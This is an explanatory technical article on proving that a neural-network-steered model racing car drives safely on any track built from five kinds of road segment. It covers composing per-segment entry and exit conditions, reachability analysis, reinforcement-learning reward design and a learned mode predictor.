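# Verifying safe driving on varying road layouts by composing proofs for road segments

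## The driving problem and why a proof for one track does not cover the next

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system cannot reach a forbidden state, given a model of how the system behaves. Engineers first applied it to circuits and software. More recently, researchers have applied it to robots and vehicles steered by a neural network, a function with many numbers that a training program adjusts. For a car, the forbidden state is usually a collision. The model has to describe the road as well as the car and its sensors, so a proof for one road does not apply to a road with a different shape.

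One way around this problem is to treat a road as a chain of standard pieces. The engineer proves that the car drives each kind of piece safely, and that it always leaves a piece in a state from which it will drive the next one safely. *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers* (Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues, 2021) did this for a simulated racing car and five kinds of road piece. *Case Study* (Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, 2019), by a partly overlapping group at the University of Pennsylvania, had already verified the same model of the car on one right-angled turn in a hallway. The models of the car and its sensor are simple enough to write down in full.

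### The car, the sensor and the track

F1/10, also written F1Tenth, is a racing competition for small autonomous cars. The real car can reach 40 miles per hour. The model describes a much slower one, at a constant throttle, and uses four numbers for its state: the position $x$ and $y$ on the ground, the heading $\theta$, and the speed $v$. They change according to the kinematic bicycle model, which merges the two front wheels into one steered wheel and the two rear wheels into one fixed wheel:

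$$\dot x = v\cos\theta, \qquad \dot y = v\sin\theta, \qquad \dot v = -c_a v + c_a c_m (a - c_h), \qquad \dot\theta = \frac{v}{\ell}\tan\phi$$

A dot marks a rate of change over time. Here $a$ is the throttle, fixed at 16, and $\phi$ is the angle of the front wheels. Ivanov and colleagues fitted the constants to the physical car for their case study: $c_a = 1.633$ governs how fast the car picks up speed, $c_m = 0.2$ describes the motor, $c_h = 4$ is the throttle the car needs before it moves, and the length $\ell$ is 0.45 m. The speed stops changing at $v = c_m(a - c_h) = 0.2 \times 12 = 2.4$ m/s, the car's top speed. The equations leave out the slip angle, the small difference between where the car points and where it travels, because most verification tools cannot handle the inverse tangent in its formula. The team saw no significant loss of accuracy at these low speeds.

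The controller, the function that turns sensor readings into steering commands, sets only the steering angle. It does this ten times a second, and at top speed the car travels 24 cm between commands. In the case study the wheels could turn at most 15 degrees either way, so the tightest circle the car can drive has a radius of $0.45/\tan 15°$, or about 1.7 m, which is more than the width of the track.

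The controller's only input is a LiDAR scan, a set of laser rays that each return the distance to the nearest obstacle in their direction. It does not receive the car's position, heading or speed. The physical unit sends out 1,081 rays, but the model keeps only 21 because verification work grows exponentially with the number of rays. These 21 are spaced 11.5 degrees apart, from 115 degrees on one side of the car's nose to 115 degrees on the other. A ray that meets nothing within 5 m returns 5 m.

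If a wall lies at perpendicular distance $d$ and a ray makes an angle $\alpha$ with the perpendicular, the ray's reading is $d/\cos\alpha$. For a car in the middle of the track, 0.75 m from the wall, turning by one degree changes the reading of a ray that points straight at the wall by about a tenth of a millimetre. A ray at 80 degrees, almost parallel to the wall, reads 4.32 m, and one more degree takes it to 4.79 m. One degree of uncertainty about the heading can therefore become almost half a metre of uncertainty in the network's input. Ivanov and colleagues identify this division by the cosine as a reason why the sensor is hard to analyse. Corners complicate the analysis further because the formula for a ray depends on which wall it hits, and a right-angled turn has four candidates.

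The track consists of segments 1.5 m wide. Each segment is a straight, a 90-degree right or left turn, or a sharp 120-degree right or left turn. The mathematical model represents each kind of segment as a mode with its own set of walls. Turns have fixed dimensions, but a straight can have any length above a minimum.

The network learns to steer through reinforcement learning, which is training by scored trial and error, so no one has to supply the correct steering angles. It steers a simulated car, a reward function scores every step, and an algorithm adjusts the network to raise the total score over many attempts. In the case study, the reward function gave 10 points for each step without a crash, deducted a little for hard steering outside the turns, and deducted 100 for a crash. Much of the method's appeal is that it doesn't require knowing the car's equations. But a network with a high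 average score can still hit the wall from a few starting positions, and the training algorithm cannot rule this out.

### A sensible network can still crash the car

The car must satisfy a safety property, which is a condition that must hold at every moment of every drive. In the compositional study, the car's reference point must stay at least 0.15 m from every wall, which amounts to treating the car as a small square. In the case study, the minimum distance was 0.3 m.

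Checking the network by itself is not enough to prove that the car is safe, because safety also depends on where the car goes after each command. Suppose an engineer proves that the network steers fully right whenever the wall ahead is closer than 1.5 m and the road opens to the right. A car heading straight for a wall needs about 1.7 m of forward room to turn parallel to it, even on its tightest circle. If the network starts the turn only at 1.5 m, it satisfies the rule but the car hits the wall.

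A documented case from aviation is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that issues turn advisories. An early prototype used 45 small neural networks in place of a very large lookup table. The networks became a popular test case for verification researchers, most of whom checked rules about inputs and outputs, such as that the system commands a turn when an intruder is directly ahead and approaching. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the networks and the aircraft together. They made the system's task easier by assuming perfect sensors, instant obedience to every advisory and an intruder that flies in a straight line. Working backwards from collision states, they still found encounters that begin outside the system's operating range and end with the two aircraft less than 500 feet apart at the same altitude.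 Checking the turning rule could not have found these encounters, because it examines a single decision, while a collision results from a long series of decisions and the aircraft's response to each.

The proof must therefore cover the closed loop of controller, sensor, car and road. Steering moves the car, the car's new position changes the scan, and the scan determines the next steering command. Sometimes a closed-loop requirement can be translated into a rule about the network alone, which an ordinary network verifier can then check. Ivanov and colleagues point out in the compositional study that such a translation is hard to find in general. Obeying the rule at every step would have to keep the car safe forever, and finding a rule that strong is most of the original problem.

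### Why long drives are hard to verify

The standard tool for analyzing the closed loop is the reachable set, which contains every state the loop can reach from a given set of starting states. In the case study, the car started anywhere in a 20 cm range across the middle of the hallway and drove for seven seconds. A simulation follows the car from one starting point in that range, while a reachability computation covers all the starting points at once by tracking the car's possible positions, headings and speeds over time. The drive is safe if none of these possible states puts the car in the forbidden zone along the walls.

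No algorithm can compute the reachable set exactly for every system that mixes continuous motion with abrupt switches, and the car is such a system because its rays jump from one wall to another. Verification tools instead compute an overapproximation, which contains every reachable state and usually some unreachable ones. If this larger set stays clear of the walls, the real one does too, and the proof is valid. If it touches a wall, the result is inconclusive, because the contact may involve only states the car can never be in.

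The enlargement compounds with each step. Suppose the tool encloses the possible positions in an upright square box, and the motion then rotates that box by 45 degrees. The smallest upright box around the rotated one has sides 1.41 times as long. After four such rotations, each followed by drawing a new upright box, the sides are four times as long, although the true set of positions has not grown. Specialists call this the wrapping effect, and Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, name it as a main reason why early tools for neural controllers lost precision so fast. Later tools use curved shapes instead of boxes, which reduces the effect considerably.

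For the racing car the sensor makes matters worse. A slightly uncertain heading produces very uncertain readings on the rays that run nearly parallel to a wall. Those readings give a range of possible steering commands, and the range of commands widens the uncertainty about the heading. Seven seconds of driving means seventy trips round this circle. A lap of a full track means several hundred, and at some point the computed set is as wide as the road, at which point the proof fails even if the car is perfectly safe. Ivanov and colleagues report that the tools available in 2021 could not get through their example tracks even when the layout was known in advance. (The precise limits belong with the verification runs themselves.)

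A classical way to avoid following the car for the whole drive is to find an invariant, a region of states where the car is safe and will still be inside the region one step later. A proof about a single step then covers a drive of any length. But finding such a region and proving the one-step property can be intractable for a controller with many parameters and a sizable state space, which is the reason Ivanov and colleagues give for not relying on invariants directly. Their method compromises by following the car step by step for one segment, where the error is still manageable, and requiring something like an invariant only where segments meet.

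### Why a new layout needs a new proof

A long drive would be hard to verify even if every road were the same. Variation in road shape is a separate difficulty, and it would remain even if reachable sets could be computed exactly.

Write $E$ for the road layout, $\pi$ for the network, $h$ for the LiDAR and $s$ for the car's four-number state. The closed loop is then

$$\dot s = f\big(s,\ \pi(h(s;E))\big), \qquad \text{with the requirement} \qquad s(t) \in \mathrm{Safe}(E) \ \text{ for all } t,$$

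where the network updates its command every tenth of a second. The layout appears twice. It fixes the safe region, since the walls are where the car must not go. It also sits inside the equation of motion, since the walls determine the scan, the scan determines the steering, and the steering determines where the car goes next. Moving a wall can therefore make the same path unsafe, and it can also make the car take a different path.

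Changing the road ahead can also change how the car drives before it gets there. Suppose a car is in the middle of a long straight, where its forward ray returns the maximum of 5 m, and the road ahead is replaced with a turn. As soon as the far wall of the turn comes within 5 m, the forward ray returns a smaller number, the network computes a different command, and the car's path may begin to differ about two seconds before it would reach that wall. A verifier therefore has to recompute every reachable set from the first moment at which any ray could return a different value, rather than just add the new turn to the end of the old proof.

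Verifying every layout separately is impractical. With five kinds of segment, there are $5^{10} = 9{,}765{,}625$ different sequences of ten segments. At one hour of computing per sequence, a single machine would need more than a thousand years. Verifying segment by segment instead requires five segment proofs and a check of each way one segment can follow another, with at most $5 \times 5 = 25$ such checks. For twenty segments, the number of sequences rises to about 95 trillion, while the total number of proofs and checks is still at most thirty.

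These figures count sequences of segment kinds rather than individual roads. There are infinitely many actual layouts, because a straight can have any length above the minimum. Some sequences, however, could not exist on flat ground because the track would run into itself. Neither point affects the comparison much, but a straight of unspecified length does need its own type of proof, described later with the segment verification.

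### Safe on which roads?

Three different claims can hide behind the statement that a learned controller is "provably safe", and they differ in which roads they cover.

A single-track claim is that the car stays clear of the walls of one layout $E_0$ from every starting state in a stated set. The aim of the case study was to prove a claim of this type for one hallway turn, a 20 cm starting range and seven seconds. Even if proved, that claim gives no assurance for a hallway with a sharper corner.

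A statistical claim concerns a whole population of roads. It assumes that roads come from some probability distribution, and uses a sample to prove that, with high probability, the average failure rate over the entire distribution is below a computed bound. *PAC-Bayes Control* (Majumdar, Farid and Sonar, 2018) applies this approach to a simulated ground robot that uses a depth sensor to steer between obstacles. From 1,000 sample environments, it derives a guarantee that the robot crosses at least 87.9% of new environments, on average, without a collision. The method requires only the ability to simulate the robot in each sample, with no description of the distribution or list of permitted shapes, so it can handle environments far messier than five tidy segments. However, a robot that crashes in one new environment out of ten still meets the guarantee. The basic guarantee also no longer applies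 if the environments start to come from a different distribution, although the paper includes an extension for that case.

A compositional claim, the kind that Ivanov and colleagues set out to prove in 2021, covers every road that can be built from a fixed list of parts. It involves no probabilities and makes no assumption about which roads are common, so it applies even if an adversary chooses the turns while the car is driving. It does assume that the parts match the list exactly. The list does not include a 100-degree bend or a track 1.4 m wide, so the claim does not apply to them, even though they might be harmless in practice.

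A crash on a new road would not contradict a single-track claim, which never covered that road. It would not contradict a statistical claim either, unless crashes kept happening more often than the bound allows. Under a compositional claim, one crash on a road built from the listed parts would show that either the proof contains an error or the real car differs from the model. This makes the compositional claim the easiest of the three to refute and, for roads that consist of standard parts, the most useful.

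Most current work on verifying learned controllers does not address which roads a guarantee covers. In *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) divide the field into step-wise methods, which examine one decision of the network, and multi-step methods, which follow the closed loop over time. Only three entries in their comparison of methods are multi-step. They warn that a controller can withstand small disturbances at every step and still become unsafe over a long drive because small errors add up. They also note that most methods assume the dynamics are known or closely approximated. One open challenge they list is whether a guarantee should apply to the controller, to one closed loop or to a whole set of possible environments. Multi-step verification also does not yet have a standard set of test problems.

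Researchers also continue to work on statistical guarantees. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (2026) addresses the concern that learned controllers may fail in new situations. It also identifies a weakness of such guarantees: the controller's behaviour is uncertain in states that training rarely visits, and a loose bound gives little information about safety.

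Manganaris and colleagues similarly conclude that methods that propagate reachable sets need highly accurate, deterministic models, and that researchers have mostly demonstrated them on small simulated systems such as quadrotors and simplified cars. They expect progress to come largely from accepting weaker guarantees in return for scale. Their directions for future research include breaking a system into parts and verifying the parts separately, mainly for hierarchical controllers and teams of robots, but they note that no one has yet done this at the scale that practical deployment requires. The 2021 racing car, with its four state variables and 21 rays, does not contradict this, but it shows that the approach can work from start to finish on a small system with a realistic type of sensor.

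## Stating what each road segment must guarantee

The compositional method assigns each kind of road segment an entry region and an exit region, both of which are sets of states. From any state in the entry region, the car must drive the segment safely and leave it in a state in the exit region. Ivanov and colleagues borrowed this scheme from the verification of ordinary computer programs, where it dates from the 1960s.

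### From program statements to road segments

Hoare introduced the notation $P\{Q\}R$ in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969). It means that if the precondition $P$ is true before the program $Q$ starts, then the postcondition $R$ is true when $Q$ finishes. Floyd had applied a similar method to flowcharts two years earlier, according to the lecture slides *Hoare's Axiomatic Semantics*.

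Suppose one piece of code adds 1 to a number and the next divides 100 by the result, which fails only if the result is 0. A programmer can prove that the first piece turns any number that is at least 0 (its precondition) into one that is at least 1 (its postcondition), and that the second piece works for any number above 0 (its precondition). The first piece's postcondition implies the second's precondition, so the programmer knows the two work in sequence without analysing them together.

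Driving a road segment corresponds to running a program, with the entry region as the precondition and the exit region as the postcondition. But Hoare's notation is too weak for a car in two respects. It concerns only the moment when the program finishes, so a car that scraped a wall but left the segment in the right place would satisfy it. It also applies only if the program finishes, so a car that stopped in the segment forever would satisfy it too. The conditions for the car must therefore also require that it stay safe throughout the segment and eventually reach the exit region.

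Before the racing car work, DeCastro, Alonso-Mora and colleagues (2017) had already built road proofs from a library of parts in *Compositional and Contract-based Verification for Autonomous Driving on Road Networks*. They verified local models of road pieces separately and joined them through assume-guarantee contracts, which specify the assumptions about each piece's surroundings and the guarantees that hold under those assumptions. They certified controllers over parts of the Manhattan road network. A new road shape required a new local model, but the rest of the library stayed valid.

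In this field, "compositional" can also mean dividing a system into parts that operate at the same time. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu, 2018) does this for an emergency braking system. One contract requires the car to stop within three seconds once the image classifier outputs "red", and another describes the images for which the classifier's output is reliable. This breaks the closed loop between the network and the rest of the car, so it needs a rule about the network alone, which is hard to find for the racing car. Ivanov and colleagues keep the loop intact and divide the drive into successive stretches.

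### The road as a hybrid automaton

The model of the car and road is a hybrid automaton, a standard way to describe a system that changes smoothly most of the time and occasionally switches from one mode of operation to another. Its definition has seven parts:

$$\mathcal{A} = (Q,\ X,\ U,\ T,\ O,\ f,\ h)$$

$Q$ is the set of five modes, one for each kind of segment. $X$ contains the car's states $s = (x, y, \theta, v)$, $U$ contains the possible commands and $O$ the possible LiDAR scans. The function $f$ is the equation of motion, $h$ turns a state into a scan, and $T$ lists the permitted switches. The full state of the model is a pair $z = (q, s)$, because the four numbers in $s$ have meaning only relative to a specific segment.

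Each segment has its own coordinates. At the start of a segment, $x$ is the distance from the left wall, $y$ is the distance from the starting line, and a car pointing straight ahead has a heading of 90 degrees. The coordinates that Ivanov and colleagues report for the 90-degree right turn imply its dimensions. The inner corner is 5 m from the starting line, the wall facing the approaching car is 6.5 m from that line, and the segment ends 6.5 m beyond the inner corner. A car leaves this turn with a heading of about zero, and the switch to the next mode resets the heading to about 90 degrees. The car itself doesn't move or rotate during a switch, because only the coordinates change.

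$Z_F$ is the set of states in which a switch can happen, namely those in which the car is at the end of its segment. Switches are urgent, meaning one occurs the moment the car reaches $Z_F$. From each of these states, $T$ contains a switch to the start of every kind of segment, including another segment of the same kind. A car at the end of a straight therefore has five possible next states. The model does not specify which one occurs, so a single automaton can represent all the roads.

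### The four conditions

Let $\mathrm{In}_q$ be the entry region of mode $q$ and $\mathrm{Out}_q$ its exit region. Let $Z_0$ be the set of starting states, and $Z_{\text{safe}}$ the set of states in which the car is far enough from the walls. Let $\varphi(z, t)$ be the state that the closed loop reaches $t$ seconds after state $z$ if the car stays in the same segment.

The start condition requires every starting state to lie in an entry region:

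$$Z_0 \subseteq \bigcup_{q} \mathrm{In}_q$$

The end condition requires exit regions to lie where segments end. Without it, a proof could bring the car to an "exit" in the middle of a segment, where no switch happens and the car drives on without any guarantee:

$$\bigcup_{q} \mathrm{Out}_q \subseteq Z_F$$

The driving condition is a requirement on each segment separately. For every mode $q$ and every state $z$ in $\mathrm{In}_q$, there must be a time $t > 0$ such that

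$$\varphi(z,t) \in \mathrm{Out}_q, \qquad \varphi(z,t') \in Z_{\text{safe}} \ \text{ for } 0 \le t' \le t, \qquad \varphi(z,t') \notin Z_F \ \text{ for } 0 \le t' < t$$

In words, the car reaches the exit region, stays clear of the walls on the way, and does not trigger a switch before it arrives. The arrival time can differ between entry states. The ban on earlier switches is needed because a segment ends at a line across the whole track, and the exit region covers only part of that line. A car that crosses the line outside the exit region switches at once and enters the next segment in a state that no proof covers.

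The joining condition links the segments. Every permitted switch out of an exit region must lead into an entry region:

$$\text{if } z \in \mathrm{Out}_q \ \text{ and } \ (z \to z') \in T, \ \text{ then } \ z' \in \mathrm{In}_{q'} \ \text{ for some } q'$$

Ivanov and colleagues choose the regions so that the start and end conditions hold, which leaves the driving and joining conditions to be checked. Only the driving condition involves the neural networks and the motion of the car. Checking the joining condition means comparing one set of numbers with another after a change of coordinates, which takes far less computation.

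### Why the conditions are enough

By the study's composition theorem, if the four conditions hold, then on every drive from a state in $Z_0$ the car is safe at every moment and passes from one segment to the next infinitely many times. The second part is the progress guarantee, which on a road of finite length means that the car reaches the end.

The proof represents a drive as an alternation of continuous stretches and instantaneous switches, where stretch $i$ lasts $t_i$ seconds. It first establishes progress by contradiction. Suppose the car makes only finitely many switches out of exit regions. By the joining condition, its state just after the last such switch is in an entry region. If there was no switch, the start condition puts its starting state in an entry region. In either case, the driving condition guarantees that the car reaches an exit region from that state without switching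 first. By the end condition, a switch is possible there, and because switches are urgent, it happens immediately. This contradicts the assumption that there were no more switches out of exit regions.

The whole drive can be proved safe by dividing it into stretches at its switches. Each stretch begins in an entry region, and the driving condition keeps the car safe from there until it reaches the exit region. A switch takes no time and does not move the car, so it adds no unsafe moment. Every moment of the drive therefore belongs to a stretch in which the car is safe.

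The last sentence depends on an assumption that is easy to overlook. Suppose the car could switch after half a second, then after a quarter, then after an eighth, and so on. It would make infinitely many switches, each of them covered by the conditions, and the proof would still describe only the first second of the drive. Specialists call this Zeno behaviour, after the Greek philosopher's paradoxes of motion. The theorem excludes it by assuming that the durations add up to infinity:

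$$\sum_{i=0}^{\infty} t_i = \infty$$

This assumption is harmless for the racing car. Ivanov and colleagues point out that the car must cross a whole segment before it can switch again, and its speed is limited. In the 90-degree turn, the entry and exit regions are about 9 m apart in a straight line. At 2.4 m/s the car needs at least 3.7 seconds to get from one to the other, so it cannot switch many times in quick succession.

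The same proofs also cover a road of any length, whether it has two segments or ten thousand, because the proof for each segment starts from an entry region whose size the engineer fixed beforehand. The overapproximation that builds up in one segment therefore does not carry over into the next, as long as the computed exit set fits inside the next segment's entry region.

### A worked example with one number

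Suppose only the car's distance from the left wall mattered, and there were only two kinds of segment, a straight and a turn. Both have the same entry region, 0.70 to 0.90 m from the wall. An engineer proves the driving condition for each and finds that the car leaves the straight between 0.75 and 0.85 m from the wall, and the turn between 0.72 and 0.88 m.

Both exit intervals lie inside the entry interval, so the joining condition holds for all four pairs: straight to straight, straight to turn, turn to straight and turn to turn. The car can drive any road made of these two segments, in any order and of any length, and it will be inside the interval from 0.70 to 0.90 m at every join.

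If the upper end of the turn's exit interval rose from 0.88 to 0.93 m, the joining condition would fail for both pairs that begin with the turn, because a car leaving the turn at, say, 0.92 m would enter the next segment in a state that no proof covers. This failure leaves a gap in the safety argument but does not show that the car can crash. At 0.93 m from the left wall of a 1.5 m track, the car is still 0.57 m from the right wall, and it may well steer back to the middle every time. The real car might not even be able to reach 0.93 m, if the extra width comes from the verification tool's overapproximation.

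The engineer could widen the entry region to 0.93 m, but would then have to prove the driving condition again, showing that the car drives both segments safely from the wider region. The exit intervals may also widen. If the car then leaves the turn at up to 0.95 m, the entry region is again too small. Finding an entry region that contains the exit intervals it produces is a separate problem, and retraining the controller to leave the turn closer to the middle may be the better solution.

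Another repair is to guarantee safety on fewer roads. Suppose the straight has a proof for entries between 0.70 and 0.95 m and still exits between 0.75 and 0.85 m. Then a turn can safely precede a straight, a straight can safely precede anything, and only a turn directly after another turn lacks a proof. Removing that switch from $T$ gives a valid theorem for all roads on which a straight follows every turn. The list of switches determines which roads the guarantee covers. Ivanov and colleagues kept the complete list, so every exit region in their study has to fit inside every entry region.

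### An unknown road and a mode predictor that makes mistakes

The proof of the theorem never uses the order of the segments. The joining condition applies to every switch in $T$, so it covers whichever segment comes next, even if that segment is not chosen until the car arrives.

The car, however, has to work out from its LiDAR scans which segment it is in. Ivanov and colleagues divide the controller into one steering function $\pi_q$ for each mode and a mode predictor $\mu$ that selects among them:

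$$\pi(o) = \pi_{\mu(o)}(o)$$

A wrong prediction selects the wrong steering function, and some wrong predictions are unavoidable. When the car crosses the starting line of the 90-degree turn, the wall ahead is 6.5 m away, so the forward ray returns the maximum of 5 m. The next ray to the right, at 11.5 degrees, meets the side wall less than 4 m away, well before the corner. For a car driving straight ahead in the middle of the track, all 21 readings match those in a straight for the first 1.3 m, or about half a second. Better training cannot prevent the error, because the scan does not yet contain any sign of the turn. Ivanov and colleagues describe the same effect for a sharp turn whose corner lies beyond the range of the LiDAR.

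The driving condition concerns one segment, but Ivanov and colleagues emphasise that it is a property of the full controller, including the mode predictor and all the steering functions. It is therefore not enough to prove that the right-turn function drives right turns safely and the straight-road function drives straights safely, because that would leave out the half second in which the straight-road function may be steering the car into a turn. The car has to reach the exit region safely with the predictions the mode predictor actually makes, even if some are wrong.

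The predictor in the study keeps its previous prediction until a network indicates that the car has left that segment, so the same scan can produce different commands depending on the stored prediction. The state must therefore include this stored prediction, which Ivanov and colleagues represent by adding modes to the automaton that they give to the verification tool. For the theorem to hold across a join, the driving condition must cover every stored prediction that the car can carry over from the previous segment.

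*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) uses a related probabilistic rule for segments in any order. Its simulated car has a perfect mode predictor, so it never misidentifies the segment. This simplifies the analysis, but the resulting bound, unlike the 2021 proof, does not cover mistakes in recognising the road.

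### The scan must depend only on the current segment

In the general description of the closed loop, the scan was $h(s; E)$, a function of the car's state and the whole road layout $E$. In the hybrid automaton it is $h(q, s)$, which depends on the car's state and only the current segment. This change makes it possible to prove a segment once and use the result on every road. It also assumes that the road beyond the current segment does not affect the scan, even though LiDAR rays do not stop at the boundary between segments.

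The assumption is plausible because walls are opaque. A corridor on the other side of a wall cannot affect the scan, however close it is, so the only walls that matter are those that a ray can reach through open track. Ivanov and colleagues relied on this in their earlier case study, where they assumed that the track is a sequence of hallways and calculated each ray from the walls around the car. Their formula treats a wall as a line that extends as far as necessary to meet the ray. When the car is close to the end of a segment, the model's forward rays therefore hit an imaginary extension of the current corridor.

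The extension agrees with the real road if the next segment begins with straight walls of the same width for as far as the rays can reach. The rays have a range of 5 m, so the inner corner of a turn must be at least 5 m from the turn's starting line. In the 90-degree turn that distance is exactly 5 m, so a car that has not yet crossed the line cannot detect the corner. The outermost rays meet a wall about 35 cm behind a car in the middle of the track, so a car just inside a new segment still detects the end of the old one. That part of the track is also straight, so the reading is correct.

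Straights need no minimum length for this purpose. If a straight is only 2 m long, the car sees past it into the first 3 m of the next segment, which are also straight. Ivanov and colleagues impose a minimum length because they prove the guarantee for straights by induction.

Ivanov and colleagues do not discuss this requirement, but it determines which roads their theorem covers. Two successive 90-degree turns must have at least $6.5 + 5 = 11.5$ m of straight track between their inner corners, more than seven times the track's width. An S-bend with corners 4 m apart is not a sequence of these segments, although people would ordinarily call it "a right turn and then a left turn". Ivanov and colleagues give numbers only for the 90-degree turn, so repeating the check for the sharp turns would require the dimensions in their code.

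If a turn had only 3 m of straight track before its corner, the wall ahead would come within sensor range half a metre before the car reached the turn. The car's last two or so commands in the previous segment would then depend on readings that the model does not contain, and the proof of that segment's exit region would no longer apply. An engineer could fix this by defining modes for pairs of segments, such as "a straight before a short turn", but this would require up to 25 driving proofs instead of five. Ivanov and colleagues chose a sensor range of 5 m for the case study because their unit gave unreliable measurements beyond that, although such sensors typically reach further. With a usable range of 10 m, every turn would need 10 m of straight track before its corner.

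Watson and colleagues explicitly state the assumption in probabilistic form. In their framework, the probability of each perception network output depends only on the current segment and the car's state within it.

Ivanov and colleagues do not address tracks that cross themselves. Their automaton does not record where the car is on the ground, because every switch starts a new set of coordinates. This is often useful, since four 90-degree right turns form a closed square ring and a fifth is the start of the second lap. But the automaton also accepts a 10 m straight followed by three right turns and another 10 m straight, and on flat ground the last straight would run into the side of the first. With all the walls in place, the road is blocked. Removing the walls where the two straights meet creates a crossroads, where the side rays pass through the openings and return readings that no straight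 produces. A crossroads is not one of the five segments, so the theorem does not apply to it. A bridge would keep both sets of walls intact, but its ramps would need a model of the car that includes slopes.

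## Training the segment controllers and the network that chooses between them

The driving and joining conditions are requirements on a finished controller and don't explain how to train one. Ivanov and colleagues first train the steering networks by reinforcement learning, then train the mode predictor on scans from segments that the trained steering networks drive. Each network has a narrow task, so it can be small, which makes it easier to train and verify.

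### Training a network for one turn

The training algorithm is TD3, short for "twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient". It trains a steering network alongside two critic networks. A critic estimates how much reward the car will collect from now on if it steers at a given angle, and the algorithm adjusts the steering network towards angles with higher estimates. TD3's predecessor, DDPG, has one critic, and its steering network tends to drift towards angles whose reward that critic overestimates. TD3 uses the lower of its two critics' estimates and updates the steering network less often than the critics, which makes training more stable. After training, the car and the proof use only the steering network.

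Each training attempt starts from a random state in the segment's entry region, which is still only a first guess at this stage. Training lasts 200,000 simulation steps, which take roughly 15 minutes to run. At ten steps per simulated second, they amount to about five and a half hours of driving, or 48 km at top speed.

The reward for each step depends on how far the car has got. Let $\phi$ be the steering angle, $d$ the car's distance from the middle of the lane, $h$ the angle by which its heading still differs from the completed turn, and $\delta$ the distance it covered during the step in the direction of the road after the turn. Then

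$$r = \begin{cases} 5 - g_i\,\phi^2 - g_m\, d & \text{before the turn} \\ 5 - 3h & \text{during the turn} \\ 5 + 10\,\delta - g_m\, d & \text{after the turn} \\ -100 & \text{in a crash} \end{cases}$$

For the 90-degree turn with LiDAR, $g_i$ is 0 and $g_m$ is 3. For the 120-degree turn, they are 0.05 and 0.5. The study's appendix gives these weights with minus signs, although its formula already subtracts them, and gives the crash term as plus 100. Taken literally, these signs would reward the car for crashing. The accompanying text describes all these terms as penalties, so the signs shown here are presumably the intended ones.

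The middle case makes the car turn promptly. If $h$ is in radians, like the other angles in the study, a car that has not begun to rotate in a 90-degree turn earns $5 - 3 \times 1.57$, or about 0.3 points per step. In a 120-degree turn, it loses 1.3 points per step until it starts to rotate.

The study also gives two different sizes for the steering networks. In the main text, each of the two layers has 64 neurons for LiDAR, and 16 for a simpler variant that receives the car's heading and its distances to the corners instead of a scan. The appendix gives 32 for every controller. With 21 inputs and one output, a network with 64 neurons per layer has 5,633 adjustable parameters, and one with 32 has 1,793. Anyone reproducing the training or verification times would have to check the released code for the size used. The discrepancy does not affect the proof, which concerns one particular set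 of trained networks.

### Why the car must return to the middle

A simpler reward, for avoiding the walls, would allow the car to finish a segment in a state that is safe but inevitably leads to an unsafe one. Suppose the car leaves a turn 20 cm from a wall, which is 5 cm outside the forbidden zone, and points towards the wall at an angle of more than 14 degrees. With the 15-degree steering limit from the earlier case study, it needs more than 5 cm to straighten out, so no controller for the next segment could keep it safe.

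Less extreme states are also a problem because the next network trained only on starts from its entry region, so its behaviour elsewhere is unpredictable. A car that avoids the walls but otherwise wanders freely could finish a segment anywhere across 1.2 m of the track's width. To satisfy the joining condition, the engineer would then have to train and verify every segment for starts across that whole width.

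The term $g_m d$ deals with this by giving the car more reward in the middle than near the edges. After a 90-degree turn, a car that drives straight down the middle at top speed covers 0.24 m per step and gets $5 + 2.4 = 7.4$ points. At the edge of the safe region, 0.6 m off the middle, it gets 5.6 points for the same driving. After a sharp turn, the difference is only 0.3 points, because $g_m$ is one-sixth as large. Ivanov and colleagues found it difficult to train a controller that stays in the middle after a sharp turn. Even so, the car has to be back in the same narrow band by the end of the segment.

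The authors found these constants by trial and error rather than deriving them from the four conditions. They repeated training and verification three or four times with different reward functions until the proof succeeded. The total effort was therefore greater than the computing time for a single training run suggests, and part of it was a person examining failed proofs and guessing what to reward instead.

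### Two steering networks for five kinds of segment

The team trained only two steering networks, one for the 90-degree right turn and one for the 120-degree right turn. For a left turn, the program reverses the order of the 21 LiDAR readings so that the left wall appears on the right. It then feeds them to the right-turn network and flips the sign of the resulting steering angle. This works because the LiDAR rays are symmetric about the direction the car faces. The 90-degree network also handles straight segments, because it steers the car close to the middle of a straight corridor.

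### How the mode predictor works

The mode predictor consists of six further networks, each with two layers of 32 neurons. One is the new-mode network $\mu_{\text{new}}$, which takes a scan and outputs a kind of segment. The rest are exit detectors, one for each of the five kinds. The exit detector $\mu_q$ outputs 0 if the car still seems to be in segment $q$ and 1 if it seems to have left. At step $k$, with scan $o_k$ and previous prediction $q_{k-1}$, the rule is

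$$q_k = \begin{cases} q_{k-1} & \text{if } \mu_{q_{k-1}}(o_k) = 0 \\ \mu_{\text{new}}(o_k) & \text{if } \mu_{q_{k-1}}(o_k) = 1 \end{cases}$$

On the very first scan, the new-mode network makes the prediction by itself.

When a car is on a straight that leads to a 90-degree right turn, the stored prediction is "straight", so the program runs the exit detector for straights every tenth of a second. While the detector outputs 0, the prediction doesn't change. When it outputs 1, the program passes the same scan to the new-mode network, which outputs, say, "90-degree right". The steering network for that turn computes the command within the same step. From the next step on, the program runs the exit detector for 90-degree right turns.

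If the new-mode network outputs "120-degree right" by mistake, the program's next step is to run the exit detector for sharp right turns on a scan that does not come from a sharp right turn. The detector should output 1, which makes the program run the new-mode network again. If both networks are correct this time, the mistake has affected one command, or 24 cm of driving.

The team collected training data by letting the finished steering networks drive, so that the scans resemble those the predictor will receive in use. They trained each exit detector on scans from its whole segment, labelled 0, and scans from the first 50 cm of the other four, labelled 1. The restriction to 50 cm makes sense because a car that has just left one segment is at the beginning of another. They trained the new-mode network on scans labelled with the correct segment, half from the first 50 cm of a segment and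 half from further in. Without the second half, it would have no examples to help it correct a mistake deep inside a turn. Training takes a few minutes per network.

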